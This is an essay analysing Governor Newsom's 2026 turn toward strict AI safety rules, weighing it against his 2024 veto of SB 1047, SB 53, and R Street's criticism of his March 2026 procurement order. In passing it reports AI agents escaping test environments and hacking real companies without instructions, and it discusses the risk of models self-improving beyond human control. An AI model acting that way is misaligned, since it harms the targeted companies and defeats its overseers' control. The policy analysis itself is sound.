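On 1 December, Newsom described a different plan at a Politico event in San Francisco. He said he would issue an executive order the following week "amplifying" newly drafted AI safety bills, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. Four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. He thought such laws could pass within a few months, and he wanted agencies to start their administrative work early so they could "hit the ground running".

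Preparing early could save time once a law exists, but until then the companies would have no new duties. Moses explains that California bills normally take effect the following January. A faster start requires a two-thirds vote for an urgency clause, or another route such as the budget or emergency powers. A bill passed in the usual way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, three years after SB 1047 would have.

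Newsom will probably not be the governor who signs it. Xavier Becerra succeeds him in January 2027 and has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His statement did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement, the newest proposal and perhaps the hardest to enforce.

Newsom's 2026 position is weaker evidence of his preferences than a signature would be, because a governor takes less political risk by recommending strict rules in his last weeks than by signing them into law and answering for the effects. He did accept some risk by publicly asking Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum. But he also had something to gain politically, as a Democrat who was criticizing Trump for leaving AI companies to police themselves.

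### Whether the evidence had arrived

Newsom can argue that he kept the promise in his veto message to follow the evidence without waiting for a major catastrophe. By September 2026 AI agents had attacked real companies, and he responded before anything worse happened. In the order, he cited the hacks and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products as reasons for acting swiftly.

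This defence is fairly convincing on the general question of timing. Someone who considered loss of control too speculative for a law in 2024 could reasonably have changed their mind after several documented cases. It would be unfair to criticize a politician both for demanding evidence and for responding to it.

The defence is weaker for his specific objections to SB 1047. The known incidents involved agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, not the small, specialized models he had warned about. Several began in test environments rather than in deployment. The new evidence therefore supported the rules for frontier developers he had rejected more than the alternative he had proposed, though it did not show that small models are safe.

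The public learned of the German case from journalists, weeks after OpenAI officials did. A state that regulates only on evidence needs a way to get it from companies that would rather keep it private. SB 1047's reporting duty would have been one way, and the wider definition that Newsom requested in September 2026 is another.

The cap on recursive self-improvement addresses a risk beyond the incidents. Companies had published evidence that AI was speeding up their research, but nobody had yet seen a model train a more powerful successor on its own and escape human control, so the case for a cap rests largely on a forecast. A state may sensibly act on a forecast when the possible harm is great, as the working group had argued in 2025. By that standard, though, the AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks that SB 1047 addressed were also a legitimate subject for a law in 2024.

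The timing would also make sense if Newsom mainly followed the industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when he vetoed it. By the time he proposed strict rules in 2026, he could cite in his order people within the AI industry, "including company leaders", who invited stricter regulation. He may instead have followed public opinion, given the alarm that Kuang described. The evidence, the industry's position and the public mood all changed within a few months, so the reversal cannot show which of them influenced him.

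Newsom did not use the order to explain his reversal. In describing his record, he mentioned the experts he convened in 2024 and his signing of SB 53 in 2025, but not the veto he issued the same day he called on those experts. He also wrote that SB 53 and his other technology laws prove innovation and growth "fully compatible with appropriate guardrails". That was a bold conclusion about a law less than nine months old, and it contrasted sharply with the "chilling effect" he had feared at Dreamforce.

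### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

Pho reports that Scott Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill. Wiener has an obvious interest in that view because he wrote the bill, but he also wrote SB 53, so he was admitting that his later law fell short.

His case is strongest on reporting. SB 1047's reporting duty would have covered behaviour that no user had requested if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Agents that hack another company without instructions come close to meeting that description. OpenAI might still have argued that taking over a website does not make a mass-casualty attack more likely, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court otherwise.

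It is much less clear that the bill would have prevented the incidents. The agents had escaped from tests, which the bill's ban on risky releases did not cover. Its required safety protocol did apply to tests, but the developer would have written that protocol. SB 53 had required large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks since January 2026, and the incidents still happened.

An outside auditor might have noticed that a test environment was insecure. But the audits would have begun only in 2026, so an auditor might not have reached OpenAI before the German case in May. The threat of a lawsuit with much larger fines than under SB 53 might also have made companies more careful.

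SB 1047 also might not have covered the models involved, since Epoch AI's rough estimate put even GPT-5 below the bill's threshold. Companies could have challenged the law in court, as xAI did with California's law on training data. The Legislature might have amended SB 1047, or the state might have enforced it badly.

Nobody can therefore know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hacks, but the veto's effect on California's preparedness is a little clearer. Had Newsom signed the bill, the state would have had audit and shutdown requirements in force in 2026, and officials with some experience enforcing them. Instead, his agencies had 59 days to study whether such rules could work.

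### R Street and the March order

Newsom had already faced a charge of inconsistency that spring over a different order. On 30 March 2026 he signed Executive Order N-5-26, on how the state buys AI. Companies that want state contracts would have to explain their policies on illegal content, biased models and violations of civil rights and free speech (Governor of California, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, 2026). The order also required the state's chief information security officer to review new federal decisions that label a company a supply chain risk (Governor of California, 2026). If the officer found a label improper, departments would get guidance on how to keep buying from that company.

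R Street, the think tank whose coalition had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, argued that this order failed the standard in his veto message. It objected that the order did not define terms such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy", and that it offered no empirical way to measure them. Nor did the order distinguish between uses, so a tool that summarizes meeting notes would face the same certification as one that tries to predict crime. R Street added that SB 1047 had at least gone through hearings and votes, while Newsom issued the order alone. (Its article dates the veto to 9 September 2024, which was the day the bill reached his desk. The veto came on 29 September.)

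The point about context is a good one, because a certificate for a note-taking tool looks like a clear case of the strict standards for basic functions that Newsom had criticized. The agencies still had to design the certifications, so they could have required less of low-risk tools, but R Street complained that the order did not tell them to.

SB 1047 would have regulated developers whether or not they dealt with the state, while the March order set conditions for selling to the government. A company that disliked those conditions could still sell to everyone else in California. R Street therefore went too far when it wrote that Newsom had adopted "the exact framework he decried". A buyer usually needs less evidence to choose its suppliers than a legislature needs to restrict an industry.

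SB 892, a bill on state purchasing that Newsom vetoed shortly before SB 1047, would have been a closer comparison. He worried that the bill would disrupt his agencies' existing work, but eighteen months later he ordered them to write their own standards for AI vendors.
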